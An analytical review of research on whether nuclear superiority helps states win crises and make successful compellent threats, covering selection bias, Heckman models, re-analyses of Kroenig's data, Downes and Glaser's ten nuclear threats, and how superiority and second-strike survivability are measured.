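| Little reason to strike first | Stability–instability: superiority doesn't help | Brinkmanship: superiority helps only if it affects resolve |
| Strong reason to strike first | Staircase: superiority helps if the crisis gets close to nuclear use | Firestorm: superiority helps |

They place Cuba in the brinkmanship group. An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles that their pilots could have fired. A Soviet submarine commander under attack from practice depth charges ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the Americans did not know he had one. Official messages between the two capitals took about six hours. In such a crisis, they expect the side that can better tolerate the danger to win.

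The 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam, in the Himalayas, is their example of a stability–instability crisis. Both countries had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, their nuclear forces were far from the standoff, and local conventional strength mattered most. A crisis between the United States and North Korea would probably be a firestorm, since each side might see an advantage in striking early and neither could be sure of controlling what followed.

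The classification of Cuba depends on whose view of the nuclear balance you use. Bell and Macdonald give most weight to Kennedy, who did not believe a first strike would protect the United States. Taylor was more confident in American superiority. If a president had shared that confidence and seen a real advantage in striking first, the same arsenals and poor communications would have made Cuba a firestorm crisis, in which superiority is supposed to help.

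Bell and Macdonald's framework does help explain cases like Congo. They expect stability–instability crises to be common in the data because leaders will enter them over minor interests. In these crises, the nuclear balance should have no effect on who wins. If superior states win them too, something else must be responsible, such as the aircraft and bases that let the United States act in central Africa when the Soviet Union could not. Bell and Macdonald expect firestorm crises, where superiority should matter most, to be the rarest.

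## Selection bias in the crises and threats we observe

Rescoring corrects the cases in a dataset but can't add disputes that ended before they became crises. Governments base their decisions about which crises to enter and which demands to make partly on who is stronger. Relative strength therefore affects which disputes are recorded, so the recorded cases are an unrepresentative sample of all disputes.

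### How a real advantage can disappear

Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes with weaker ones. In 80 of them, the weaker government cares little about the issue and gives way as soon as the strong state asks. In the other 20, it cares a great deal and refuses, and a crisis follows. The strong state wins ten of these crises and drops its demand in the other ten when it discovers how committed its opponent is. It gets its way in 90 of the 100 disputes, but a crisis dataset would contain only the 20 crises. Its record there is ten wins and ten losses, so strength would appear to make no difference.

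The political scientist James Fearon developed this argument in the 1990s. As Downes and Glaser summarise it, governments take account of all the visible power and interests before they enter a crisis, so these factors shouldn't predict who backs down once both sides have escalated. The outcome depends on what governments couldn't see at the start, mainly how much the other side cares. They learn this from the costly or dangerous steps the other side takes during the crisis.

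Fearon went further for threats made to protect an ally. If a protector visibly cares about its ally, only very determined states will challenge it, so he expected its threats to fail more often once a challenge came. Downes and Glaser reply that both sides would then be determined, so each would be about equally likely to win. Neither answer holds in general, because the result depends on how determined the remaining opponents are. If the strong state in the example won only five of its 20 crises, strength would look like a handicap in the data, even though the state got its way in 85 of 100 disputes. Fanlo and Sukin's finding that very large leads don't help could have arisen this way.

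Selection can also make a strong state's advantage look larger than it is. If the state could recognise its ten most determined opponents in advance and left them alone, it would win all ten of the remaining crises.

Kroenig's estimate is therefore too low if weaker states mostly avoided crises they expected to lose, and too high if superior states mostly picked opponents who were likely to give in. Fearon's argument makes it a little surprising that Kroenig found any association, since governments usually knew roughly who had more warheads. They may have given the nuclear balance too little weight at the start of a crisis. Or having more warheads may be correlated with something harder to observe, such as a greater willingness to run risks.

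Sechser and Fuhrmann's data would miss any early concessions that nuclear weapons produce, because a target that yields to a quiet request never receives a threat. But nuclear states' threats already succeed less often than other states' threats, and even that lower rate would overstate their leverage if they threatened only the targets most likely to comply.

### The size of the demand

A state also chooses how much to ask for, which makes success rates misleading. A game theorist at the University at Buffalo explained why in a Duck of Minerva post during the 2013 exchange.

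In the post's example, two challengers each want territory from a defender. A war would give the strong challenger 80 percent of the territory and the weak one 20 percent. Each defender is equally likely to see war as being as bad as losing another 10 percent of the territory or only as bad as losing another 1 percent. The strong challenger can therefore demand 81 percent and be sure of getting it, or demand 90 percent and have an even chance of getting it. The weak challenger can be sure of 21 percent or have an even chance of getting 30 percent.

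If both take the gamble, each succeeds half the time. On average, threats win the strong challenger 45 percent of the territory and the weak challenger 15 percent. Refused demands lead to war, and including the territory each challenger takes by fighting raises the averages to 85 and 25 percent, before the costs of fighting. A study that recorded only whether the target complied would find no difference between the two challengers.

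Weak challengers can even succeed more often than strong ones. With these numbers, a challenger should gamble on a larger demand if the harm it would suffer from war is equivalent to less than 8 percent of the territory. If that harm is 5 percent for the strong challenger and 12 percent for the weak one, the strong challenger should demand 90 percent of the territory and the weak one a safe 21 percent. The weak challenger's threats would then always succeed, while the strong one's would succeed half the time. This could partly explain why, in Sechser's data, challengers that outspent their targets on the military succeeded less often than other challengers.

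The same problem affects Kroenig's study, because ICB scores each state against its own goals. If superior states aim higher, they win less often but gain more when they do, so comparing win rates understates their advantage. The post concluded that researchers need to know what each side gets, but that nobody has a good measure of this.

But large demands probably can't account for all the failures. *Standoffs* lists failed threats by nuclear states whose demands the target could have met without much risk to its security. In the 1980s South Africa told neighbouring states to crack down on insurgents from the African National Congress, and from 1979 to 1981 the United States demanded the release of its embassy staff in Tehran. These demands were small in military terms, but giving in might have done those governments serious political harm at home. To test the explanation properly, someone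 would have to grade each demand by how much complying would harm the target, ideally without knowing whether the challenger had nuclear weapons.

### Controls and the Heckman model

Kroenig (2013) tried to correct for selection by controlling for which state had started the crisis, and Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) tried to do so by controlling for the stakes.

Controlling for which state started the crisis helps if states that start crises are generally more determined. But a state that starts a crisis despite having fewer warheads than its opponent probably has an unusually strong reason to do so, while a state with more warheads may start one over something minor. Comparing the two still mixes the effect of warheads with the effect of resolve that researchers can't observe.

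The control for stakes has a different weakness. In their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states did badly because they made threats only when the stakes were highest, and found no evidence of this. Downes and Glaser note that Gavin had criticised the variable Sechser and Fuhrmann used to measure stakes. A rough measure might miss a real pattern.

Both articles also used a Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman, and both kept their conclusions. The model has one equation for whether a state enters a crisis and another for whether it wins:

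entry = a₀ + a₁ × superiority + a₂ × Z + u

victory = b₀ + b₁ × superiority + v

The state enters if the first total is above zero and wins if the second is, but the analyst sees wins or losses only for states that entered. The terms u and v stand for everything the analyst can't observe. If hidden resolve makes a state more likely both to enter and to win, u and v tend to be high together.

The model uses the entry equation to estimate how unusual the states in the data are. If a state enters despite an estimated 10 percent chance of doing so, its u is on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. For a state that enters with an estimated 90 percent chance, the figure is only about 0.2. Heckman's original method adds this figure to the outcome equation as another variable, so that the analysis doesn't attribute the effect of hidden resolve to superiority. For yes-or-no outcomes,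 analysts usually apply the same idea by estimating the two equations together.

Z must affect whether a state enters a crisis without affecting who wins. If there is no such variable, the correction is almost entirely determined by the other variables in the outcome equation. The model can then separate the effect of superiority from selection only by assuming that the unobserved factors follow a particular bell-shaped curve, an assumption nobody can check.

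For nuclear crises, it is hard to find a convincing variable that affects whether a crisis occurs but not who wins it. Neighbours quarrel more often than distant states, but Kroenig found that distance also helps predict who wins. Alliances have the same problem, since they draw a state into crises and also give it more at stake.

The small sample makes this worse. An analyst can add thousands of peaceful years to the entry equation, but the outcome equation still has only Kroenig's 26 confrontations. Higgins and colleagues found that the superior and inferior states in Kroenig's data rarely resemble each other on the relevant control variables. A regression therefore has to extrapolate to how an inferior state with American wealth and alliances would have done, and the result depends heavily on the form of the equation.

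The corrections make it less likely that selection on something easy to measure, such as who started the crisis, explains either result. They do little to address selection on hidden resolve or the size of demands, which are the main problems.

### Who starts nuclear crises

Researchers can also study directly which states start crises. If nuclear inferiority makes states avoid crises, they should start fewer against superior opponents. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested this with new data on strategic nuclear forces. Having a larger arsenal than a nuclear-armed opponent didn't reduce the chance that the opponent would start a crisis, and this result held with several measures of the nuclear balance.

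This weakens one defence of Kroenig's theory, that the crisis record understates the effect of superiority because superiority works mostly by keeping weaker states out of crises. But Suh's test covers only crises that the opponent starts, so it would miss a weaker state that quietly gave in to a superior state's demand. Some states may also start crises because they are inferior, as Rusk suggested Khrushchev had done in Cuba. If superiority deters some opponents and provokes others, its average effect could be close to zero even though the nuclear balance influenced many decisions.

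Entry does seem to depend on another feature of the nuclear balance, its stability. Analysts usually call a balance stable if neither side could gain by striking first. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compared pairs of nuclear-armed states under stable and unstable balances. Moving from an unstable to a stable balance was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute, or about ten and a half times the original probability. The evidence indicated that this was not because certain kinds of states had ended up with stable balances.

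If that result is right, datasets contain a disproportionate number of disputes from the conditions in which nuclear superiority should matter least. A study that pools these disputes with more dangerous confrontations would underestimate the effect of superiority in the dangerous ones. However, many militarized disputes are minor incidents, so the increase in serious crises may be much smaller.

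States also choose whether to build nuclear weapons. Beardsley argued in the reviews by Trager and colleagues that this choice may bias Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison even more than the choice of when to make threats. States that have struggled to get their way, or that want more from others, may be more likely to build nuclear weapons. Their threats could fail as often as other states' threats even if the weapons help, because their threats would have failed more often without the weapons.

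Israel and South Africa fit this description, since both built nuclear weapons while surrounded by hostile states. But their threats may also have failed because their weapons were secret.

Governments also choose the size of their arsenals. A government that expects to confront its rivals, and is willing to run risks when it does, has more reason to build thousands of warheads. It might win crises because of that willingness, but in Kroenig's regression the wins would appear to be an effect of the warheads.

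### Threats that a target could foresee

In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) use selection to explain when the nuclear balance should matter. They divide nuclear threats into those that grow out of a crisis the target could have left and those that surprise the target.

Downes and Glaser define their cases more narrowly than Sechser and Fuhrmann or Kroenig did in their 2013 articles, counting only compellent threats that include an open or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon. In the January 2024 draft of their article, they found only ten such threats since 1945. By their count, about 12 percent of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data qualify, and about 17 percent of Kroenig's observations contain one.

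Other things being equal, they expect a nuclear threat to work better if the challenger has the nuclear advantage, is less vulnerable to retaliation, and has a lot at stake, both in absolute terms and compared with the target. A moral or political norm against using nuclear weapons makes the threat less credible. So does an easy conventional way of getting the same thing, because the target will expect the challenger to use that instead.

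But other things are rarely equal by the time a state makes a nuclear threat. In what Downes and Glaser call the selection model, each side has already had several chances to back out of the dispute. Those with little at stake or weak forces have mostly done so, and the remaining opponents are well matched. The challenger may have more warheads, but a target that stayed in anyway probably cares more about the issue or has other military strengths. The nuclear balance therefore won't predict which threats succeed. That will depend on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares.

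In the surprise model, the target either doesn't know that the challenger has nuclear weapons or has dismissed the possibility of a nuclear threat. The target has already accounted for conventional strength and interests, but not for the nuclear balance. Conventional strength and interests therefore shouldn't predict the outcome, and a challenger with a large nuclear advantage should usually win. A secret lead in military AI could surprise a target in a similar way.

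The difference depends on what the target expected. Suppose a target has 10 at stake and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If it thinks the chance of war is 0.1 percent, its expected loss is 1, and it stays in the dispute. A sudden threat that raises the chance to 2 percent raises the expected loss to 20, so it should concede. A target that had expected a 2 percent risk from the start would have avoided the dispute unless it had more than 20 at stake. Most real cases fall between these two, and Downes and Glaser accept that the balance can have some effect if the target had only partly anticipated the danger.

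A surprise from a challenger with an equal or smaller arsenal can still work, but it works by showing that the challenger cares more than the target had realised. If the challenger joins a conflict late, as the Soviet Union did at Suez, the target never chose to confront it, so all the factors should matter.

### The ten threats

The table shows how Downes and Glaser classified the threats in the 2024 draft.

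| Year | Challenger and target | Demand | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez canal region | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
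| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | End support for terrorist groups and hand over suspects | Selection | No |

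Three of the ten (30 percent) succeeded, according to the draft; the published article's abstract gives no success rate. With ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Downes and Glaser also accept that states may avoid threatening very determined targets, which would make the observed rate too high. They say they aim to explain when threats work, not to estimate how often.

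Unlike MCT, their scoring asks whether the threat contributed to the outcome, so they count Suez as a failure.

If Cuba counts as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats succeeded, compared with one of the six others. A difference at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in three. The more specific prediction, that the nuclear balance decides surprise cases, has even less support. Japan and Cuba fit it, and so does Suez if the balance means the ability to do damage, since Soviet missiles had a short range. Egypt doesn't fit, because the American threat failed even though Egypt had no nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser explain that the warning was vague and many steps removed from nuclear use, which is plausible but isn't part of the surprise model.

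Japan is the clearest case of surprise, because its leaders didn't know the atomic bomb existed. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Truman threatened more attacks unless Japan surrendered. Most of the Japanese cabinet understood that other cities could be next, but the cabinet remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. The Soviet Union had also invaded Manchuria three days after Hiroshima, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the invasion mattered more. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant role.

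They count Cuba as partly a surprise because Khrushchev expected to have the missiles ready before Washington found them, so he hadn't planned for a nuclear confrontation. The threat they list is the American move to DEFCON 2 on 24 October. But by their own account, news of it reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision the next day to withdraw the missiles. He feared an invasion of Cuba and thought it would lead to nuclear war. This is better evidence that the danger of nuclear war influenced him than that the American lead in warheads did.

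### The two Soviet threats of 1969

The border crisis between the Soviet Union and China best supports the idea that signals determine the outcome of foreseeable cases, because China changed its answer between June and October even though the nuclear balance hardly changed.

In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and China still refused to return to border talks. In August the Soviet Union asked foreign governments and communist parties about a possible strike on those sites. On 27 August the CIA director, Richard Helms, told reporters about these inquiries. The same day, the Chinese Communist Party put Zhou Enlai in charge of a group to evacuate people and industry from the big cities and told residents to dig shelters.

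When Zhou met the Soviet premier on 11 September, China kept its condition that Moscow recognise the old border treaties as unequal. Five days later a journalist linked to Soviet intelligence wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear forces were aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities. China dropped the condition on 7 October and agreed to talks.

The political scientist Hyun-Binn Cho has suggested another reason for the change. Romanian diplomats had told China that President Nixon wanted better relations, and Chinese officials thought resuming talks with Moscow might help bring this about. Downes and Glaser reply that Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians don't mention Nixon's message, and that Cho accepts that the August threat had an immediate effect in Beijing. The evacuation orders are stronger evidence than either point because they show that Chinese leaders thought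 an attack was possible.

It is less clear that the crisis belongs in the selection group. Downes and Glaser think Mao probably didn't consider Soviet nuclear weapons when he ordered the attack on Zhenbao in March, because he expected only a minor border clash. That resembles their description of a surprise. If the June threat was a surprise, then a challenger with an enormous nuclear advantage surprised its target and still failed, the opposite of what the surprise model predicts. They could answer that Soviet threats of retaliation in March had already warned Mao, but then how a case is classified depends on when the crisis is said to begin.

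### Concessions that leave no trace

A list of threats also leaves out any target that gave in before the challenger threatened it. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened with nuclear threats. They argue that a state would expect such a threat only over something very important, and historians would have noticed such a major concession. The target would also do better to wait, because the threat might never come, and if it did, the target could usually still give in.

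This is a reasonable argument about open nuclear threats, but it doesn't apply to the quiet concessions that could distort the 2013 studies. Small concessions to a powerful neighbour are common and easy to overlook, and the neighbour's nuclear weapons may or may not have influenced them.

Some scholars claim that merely acquiring nuclear weapons wins concessions. Downes and Glaser examined four examples offered by Anderson, Debs and Monteiro, and three involved concessions from allies. In the fourth, China built the bomb and the United States later recognised the People's Republic, but Washington also wanted China's help in isolating the Soviet Union.

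### A smaller arsenal over Taiwan

Downes and Glaser's argument implies that a state with a much smaller arsenal could sometimes win. They imagine that China invades Taiwan, American forces defeat the invasion, and China then threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the United States withdraws. They think the threat could be credible enough to make Washington back down, despite its larger arsenal, if China's actions during the crisis showed that it cared more about Taiwan than the Americans had expected.

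Their ten cases contain no success of this kind. The challenger had more warheads than its target in all three successes, including the Sino-Soviet case that they use to show that signals matter. The two Soviet threats over Berlin, the only ones against a clearly superior opponent, both failed, as Kroenig's theory also predicts. But with three successes among ten threats, two threats chosen at random would both be failures 47 percent of the time.

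## Measuring superiority by more than warhead counts

Researchers who study nuclear crises nearly always identify the superior side by counting warheads. If the count poorly predicts how much each country would suffer in a war, researchers using it in a regression can miss a real effect of the nuclear balance, or attribute to the balance an effect that something else caused.

### What a count leaves out

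The 2013 articles measured superiority by whether a state had more warheads than its opponent, by its share of their combined total, A/(A + B), and by the difference between the two arsenals on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the largest gaps from dominating the results.

A state with 2 warheads facing a state with 1 has a share of 0.67, and so does a state with 20,000 facing one with 10,000. A war might destroy three cities in the first case, while neither country would survive as a functioning society in the second. The difference measure separates these two cases, but it gives the same score to a state with 300 warheads facing an opponent with none and a state with 10,300 facing an opponent with 10,000.

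Kroenig's theory is about how much each side would lose, and that depends heavily on what survives a first strike. Suppose, in an invented example, that a country keeps 200 warheads in 200 silos and its opponent fires two warheads at each silo. If each shot has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, about 50 of the 200 survive. If the opponent improves its missiles so that each shot has an 80 percent chance, about 8 survive. If the country then moves 40 of its warheads to submarines that the opponent can't find, about 46 survive, even though neither arsenal has changed in size.

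Total explosive power isn't a good substitute for the warhead count. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so ten one-megaton warheads can destroy more than twice the area that one ten-megaton warhead can. Against a silo, accuracy matters more than yield. Analysts often summarise a warhead's effectiveness against such targets as

Y^(2/3) / CEP²

where Y is the yield and CEP is the radius within which half the shots land. Halving that radius is worth as much as multiplying the yield by eight.

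Researchers keep using warhead counts partly because the alternatives are hard to get.

| Feature | Available data |
|---|---|
| Total warheads | Yearly estimates for every nuclear state, but with wide ranges for Israel, India and Pakistan |
| Strategic warheads and delivery vehicles | Long American and Soviet series, plus figures the two countries declared in arms control talks |
| Megatonnage | Good for the United States and the Soviet Union, patchy for others |
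| Accuracy | Estimates for many American and Soviet missiles, often from the other side's intelligence |
| Survivability | Researchers can code it yes or no from the types of weapons a state has |
| Warning, command and defences | Mostly case studies, with little agreement on how well the systems would have worked |
| Damage after a first strike | Requires a model of the war |

*Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (2010) charts the number of American and Soviet (later Russian) warheads from 1945 to 2002, and the megatonnage of both countries' intercontinental missiles from 1959.

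In his 2018 book, Kroenig estimated the damage from a war by the number of warheads that would land, the cities they would hit and the people they would kill. In the roundtable by Goldgeier and colleagues, Glaser pointed out that these estimates covered current forces, not American and Soviet forces at the height of the Cold War, when many of the crises in the data took place. He also said he knew of no unclassified study that properly estimated the effects of economic and social collapse.

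### Testing the warhead count on one pair of states

Kroenig defends using warhead counts by arguing that other nuclear capabilities tend to rise with them. A state that can afford thousands of warheads can usually also afford submarines, accurate missiles and good warning systems. The American–Soviet pair is a reasonable place to check this because it is the best documented. The table shows which side was ahead.

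| Measure | 1962 | 1973 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total warheads | United States, about 8 to 1 | United States, somewhat under 2 to 1 | Soviet Union, narrowly |
| Strategic warheads | United States | United States | United States |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | United States | Soviet Union, about 3 to 2 | Soviet Union, 1,398 to 1,054 |
| Heavy bombers | United States | United States | United States, 573 to 156 |

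In 1962 the United States was ahead whichever measure is used. By the October 1973 alert, who was ahead depended on the measure, because the United States had far more warheads but the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles. Both countries also had missile submarines by then, so one could reasonably say that neither was superior.

Counting strategic warheads instead of total warheads weakens one of the more useful comparisons in Kroenig's data. By total warheads, the United States won 6 of the 10 American–Soviet crises in which it was ahead and none of the 3 in which it was behind. By strategic warheads, it was still ahead when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, so the record becomes 6 of 11 and none of 2. If the six victories had fallen at random among the thirteen crises, a split this favourable to superiority would have occurred 27 percent of the time, compared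 with 12 percent using total warheads. If the United States was also ahead in strategic warheads in 1983 and 1984, it was not behind in any of the thirteen crises.

Kroenig's defence therefore works when one side has a very large lead, but it doesn't work well near parity, where each side is ahead in some parts of the arsenal.

### The Harvard re-analysis

Higgins and colleagues, three political scientists at Harvard, re-ran Kroenig's full model in a 2013 draft. They first corrected the statistics and left his crisis scores unchanged. Kroenig had meant to group the two rows of data for each confrontation, but a faulty identifier produced 17 groups instead of 26. Fixing the identifier made the standard error for superiority about 43 percent larger and raised the p-value from 0.003 to 0.039.

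A further correction for small samples raised the p-value to 0.072. Together, the two steps widened the margin of error around the estimated effect of superiority by a little over 60 percent, but they did not change the estimate itself.

Kroenig's result held up less well in some of his own checks once the margin of error was wider. When Higgins and colleagues applied the small-sample correction and left out one crisis at a time, the result was significant at the 0.05 level only without the crisis over Angola. Dropping Britain and France made it insignificant even with the less strict correction.

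Higgins and colleagues then questioned seven of Kroenig's coding decisions. Three of their revisions removed cases: France in the Berlin Wall crisis, the Congo in 1964, and the Soviet–Israeli pair in the Six-Day War of 1967. Kroenig had relied on reports that Israel put nuclear warheads on two missiles just before that war. Higgins and colleagues instead cited the CIA director, who told a US National Security Council meeting on 24 May 1967 that there were no nuclear weapons in the area.

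Three other revisions changed how crisis outcomes were scored. Two restored the ICB scores for the Ussuri clash (a stalemate) and the Korean War (a Soviet victory), and the third rescored the 1995 Taiwan Strait crisis as a stalemate because China may never have intended to invade. Another revision treated neither India nor Pakistan as superior in 1999 and 2001.

It would be unreasonable to assume that every revision was right, so they used a simulation. They chose a probability that each revision was correct, and the computer then picked the old or new coding for every disputed entry at random. They repeated this 200 times, ran the regression on each dataset and combined the results:

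total variance = average variance within the datasets + (1 + 1/200) × variance between their estimates

The second term adds uncertainty about the coding to the ordinary statistical uncertainty. If the full set of revisions had even a 5 percent chance of being right, superiority was no longer significant at the 0.10 level. That threshold rose to about 20 percent without the change to India and Pakistan, and to about 50 percent when only the two ICB outcomes were in dispute.

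The 5 percent figure is less damaging than it sounds. The p-value was already 0.072 before any recoding, so a small change was enough to push it past 0.10. Most of the revisions also count against superiority. If five of them are applied to the sixteen pairs with a single winner, the superior side loses a victory in each of the French, Congo, Ussuri and Taiwan pairs, and the inferior side gains one in Korea if the United States did not also win. The split then changes from 13–3 to 9–4 (this calculation is not in the draft). The superior side's share falls from 81 to 69 percent, and the p-value rises to 0.27. Superior states still win more often, but chance could easily produce a margin of that size.

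Their most serious objection is that the side with nuclear superiority also had conventional superiority in all but two cases. Conventional superiority and regime type, meaning how democratic each state was, together predicted nuclear superiority perfectly. When they replaced Kroenig's continuous measure of conventional strength with a yes-or-no variable, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.38. A better measure of the nuclear balance can solve this problem only if it changes which side counts as superior in a good number of crises.

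### Survivable forces

Higgins and colleagues found more consistent results for a state's own second-strike capability. In nearly every version of the model, states with a secure second strike were more likely to win. The result was significant at the 0.05 level in all but two versions, where the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10.

They explained this with a variation on Kroenig's model. A state whose weapons might not survive an attack has more to lose from escalation, so it should accept less risk.

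This doesn't directly test Jervis and Glaser's argument, which is about crises in which both sides can retaliate. The states without a secure second strike probably include India, Pakistan and Israel, which differ from the Cold War powers in many other ways. Crises between India and Pakistan that ended without a winner would help produce the same association. Higgins and colleagues called the finding tentative and urged extreme caution about drawing conclusions from so few crises.

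### What leaders knew about the balance

Even an accurate measure of forces can be a poor measure of what influenced a crisis. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. If a president believed in the gap, a researcher using today's estimates of the two arsenals would overstate that president's confidence.

Logan made this one of his two main criticisms of the statistical literature. The other was that governments judge the nuclear balance by several quantitative and qualitative characteristics, not just the number of warheads. He repeated two prominent studies with new data and found that their results depended on how the balance was measured. His archival and interview evidence from the Cold War also suggests that American and Soviet leaders interpreted the balance inconsistently and subjectively, and that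 the two sides often saw it differently.

Poor information could also hide a real effect. Suppose that believing itself superior raises a state's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, but researchers misidentify which side held that belief in 20 percent of crises. If these mistakes are random, the measured advantage is only 24 points (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40). If they aren't random, the measured advantage could be too large or too small. Logan's evidence therefore weakens Kroenig's positive result, but it also makes a null result weaker evidence that the balance didn't matter.

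South Asia is the clearest example, with estimates cited by Higgins and colleagues ranging from effectively zero to 90 warheads for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan. American intelligence after the 1998 tests suggested that earlier figures had been too high for India and too low for Pakistan. In their version of Kroenig's simplest test, which compares superiority with victory without controls, the association was statistically significant only if India was counted as the superior side.

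### Very large leads

Fanlo and Sukin avoided some of these problems by looking at crises in which the ranking was clear. They thought the ratio itself was unsuitable for a regression because there are too few crises to estimate its effect reliably.

As described earlier, the advantage of superiority disappears without the crises in which neither side had at least twice as many warheads as the other. Those are mainly American–Soviet crises from 1973 onwards and crises between India and Pakistan. The warhead count is least reliable in those crises, and it doesn't predict victory in the rest, where it is most reliable.

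They also tried a measure, described in the Carnegie Endowment paper, that is closer to what Kroenig's theory requires. A state counts as superior only if it has at least three times as many warheads as its opponent and also has a secure second strike. They still found no dependable advantage. If the opponent's weapons are on submarines, however, having three times as many warheads doesn't guarantee that a state can limit the damage it would suffer.

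Fanlo and Sukin attribute the result partly to selection. They expect a vastly weaker state to give in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would also threaten its existence.

In their replication data for *A Test of Resolve*, however, Ashley and Kim report a positive relationship between the asymmetry of two nuclear arsenals and favourable crisis outcomes. Fanlo and Sukin's finding that large leads don't help is still more convincing, because they tested many thresholds and six ways of scoring outcomes.

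### Whether second-strike forces were really secure

Survivability is no easier to measure than superiority. Fanlo and Sukin credit a state with a secure second strike if it has submarine-launched missiles, mobile missiles or nuclear-armed aircraft on continuous airborne alert. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't account for whether an enemy can find the submarines.

Austin Long and Brendan Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States had become better at finding such weapons than most scholars realised. During the Cold War, American listening devices on the seabed picked up noisy Soviet submarines, and American attack submarines followed some of them. In the invented example above, an attacker that could find and destroy half of the warheads at sea would cut the number of surviving warheads from 46 to about 26.

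Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made a similar argument about later forces. In 2006 they wrote that the United States had achieved, or would soon achieve, nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. Ruiz and Preble note that Lieber and Press were describing primacy, not recommending it, and recognised that fear of such a strike might lead an adversary to act rashly. In a 2017 article, Lieber and Press attributed the growing vulnerability of arsenals to changes in technology, chiefly better accuracy and better sensors. According to *Solving Nuclear Puzzle* (2020), a review in Providence, their 2020 book argues that nuclear stalemates are unstable because rising powers and innovation can break them.

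If these four scholars are right, the data may contain errors that no warhead count would reveal. A researcher might record that both sides had a second-strike capability in a crisis where the Soviet Union's retaliatory force was in fact vulnerable. The American advantage in damage limitation would then be larger than the data show. That advantage may not have given the United States any leverage, since much of the tracking was secret and a government can't be intimidated by a weakness it doesn't know it has. Green and Long argued in a 2017 article that Soviet officials did worry about the survival of their forces late in the Cold War, which would partly answer this objection.

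Critics reply that a state needs only enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage. Ruiz and Preble argue that plans for superiority also assume the opponent will do nothing to protect its forces. The think tank Defense Priorities sees new counterforce technology as cause for concern but not panic. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books critical of the nuclear revolution, points out that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and that conventional wars between nuclear powers have been very rare. That record fits the idea that even an imperfect deterrent makes leaders cautious, but it is weaker evidence about who gets their way in a crisis.

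A simple calculation supports both sides. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 warheads still faces an 87 percent chance that at least one survives, so no leader could count on escaping retaliation. But on average only two warheads would survive, and they would do far less damage than 200. Lieber and Press can be right that damage limitation is feasible even if no president would dare to rely on it.

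*On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model in which the nuclear balance can matter militarily and might let a state escape the stalemate. Even so, greater nuclear capabilities clearly improve security only under narrow conditions. So even if second-strike forces are vulnerable, pursuing superiority doesn't necessarily make a state safer.

### Which findings survive

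Kroenig's positive association between nuclear superiority and winning crises is the least robust of the main results. It holds when superiority means simply having more warheads than the opponent, but Fanlo and Sukin could not reproduce it for clear leads. It also weakens after the statistical corrections and, in the American–Soviet crises, when only strategic warheads are counted. The side with more warheads still tends to win, but that could just as well be due to its conventional forces.

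The null results hold up better. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that greater nuclear strength gave compellent threats no clear advantage on any of their measures, although nearly all of those measures are versions of the warhead count. Suh's null result on who starts crises is less open to the objection that it relies on warhead counts, because it comes from new data on strategic forces.

However, a null result is more likely than a positive one to persist when the measure changes. Random errors in measuring the balance usually shrink an estimated effect towards zero, so researchers can try several poor measures and find no effect even when there is one. The evidence against a large and dependable benefit from having more warheads is fairly good, but the evidence against a benefit from real damage limitation is much weaker, because researchers have hardly measured damage limitation.

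## Threats by states with a nuclear monopoly or overwhelming force

A state whose opponent has no nuclear weapons doesn't need damage limitation, because it faces no nuclear retaliation. It is also clear which side is superior, so errors in the warhead counts hardly matter. If a big enough military advantage lets a state compel others, the effect should be easiest to find in these cases.

### Monopolies in the two kinds of data

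In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, challengers with a nuclear monopoly over their target got everything they demanded, without using force, in 7 of 44 attempts (16 percent). *Standoffs* reports a 33 percent success rate for all other threats, a statistically significant difference. After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and past conflict, a nuclear challenger has a predicted 24 percent chance of success against a non-nuclear target, compared with 40 percent when neither side has nuclear weapons.

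A rough calculation from the raw success rates suggests that monopolists were about 4 to 30 percentage points less likely to succeed than other challengers. Without the threats by Israel and South Africa, whose weapons were secret, monopolists succeeded 21 percent of the time, and the interval runs from 27 points worse than other challengers to 4 points better. It is therefore doubtful that a monopoly makes threats less effective, but there is no sign that it makes them much more effective.

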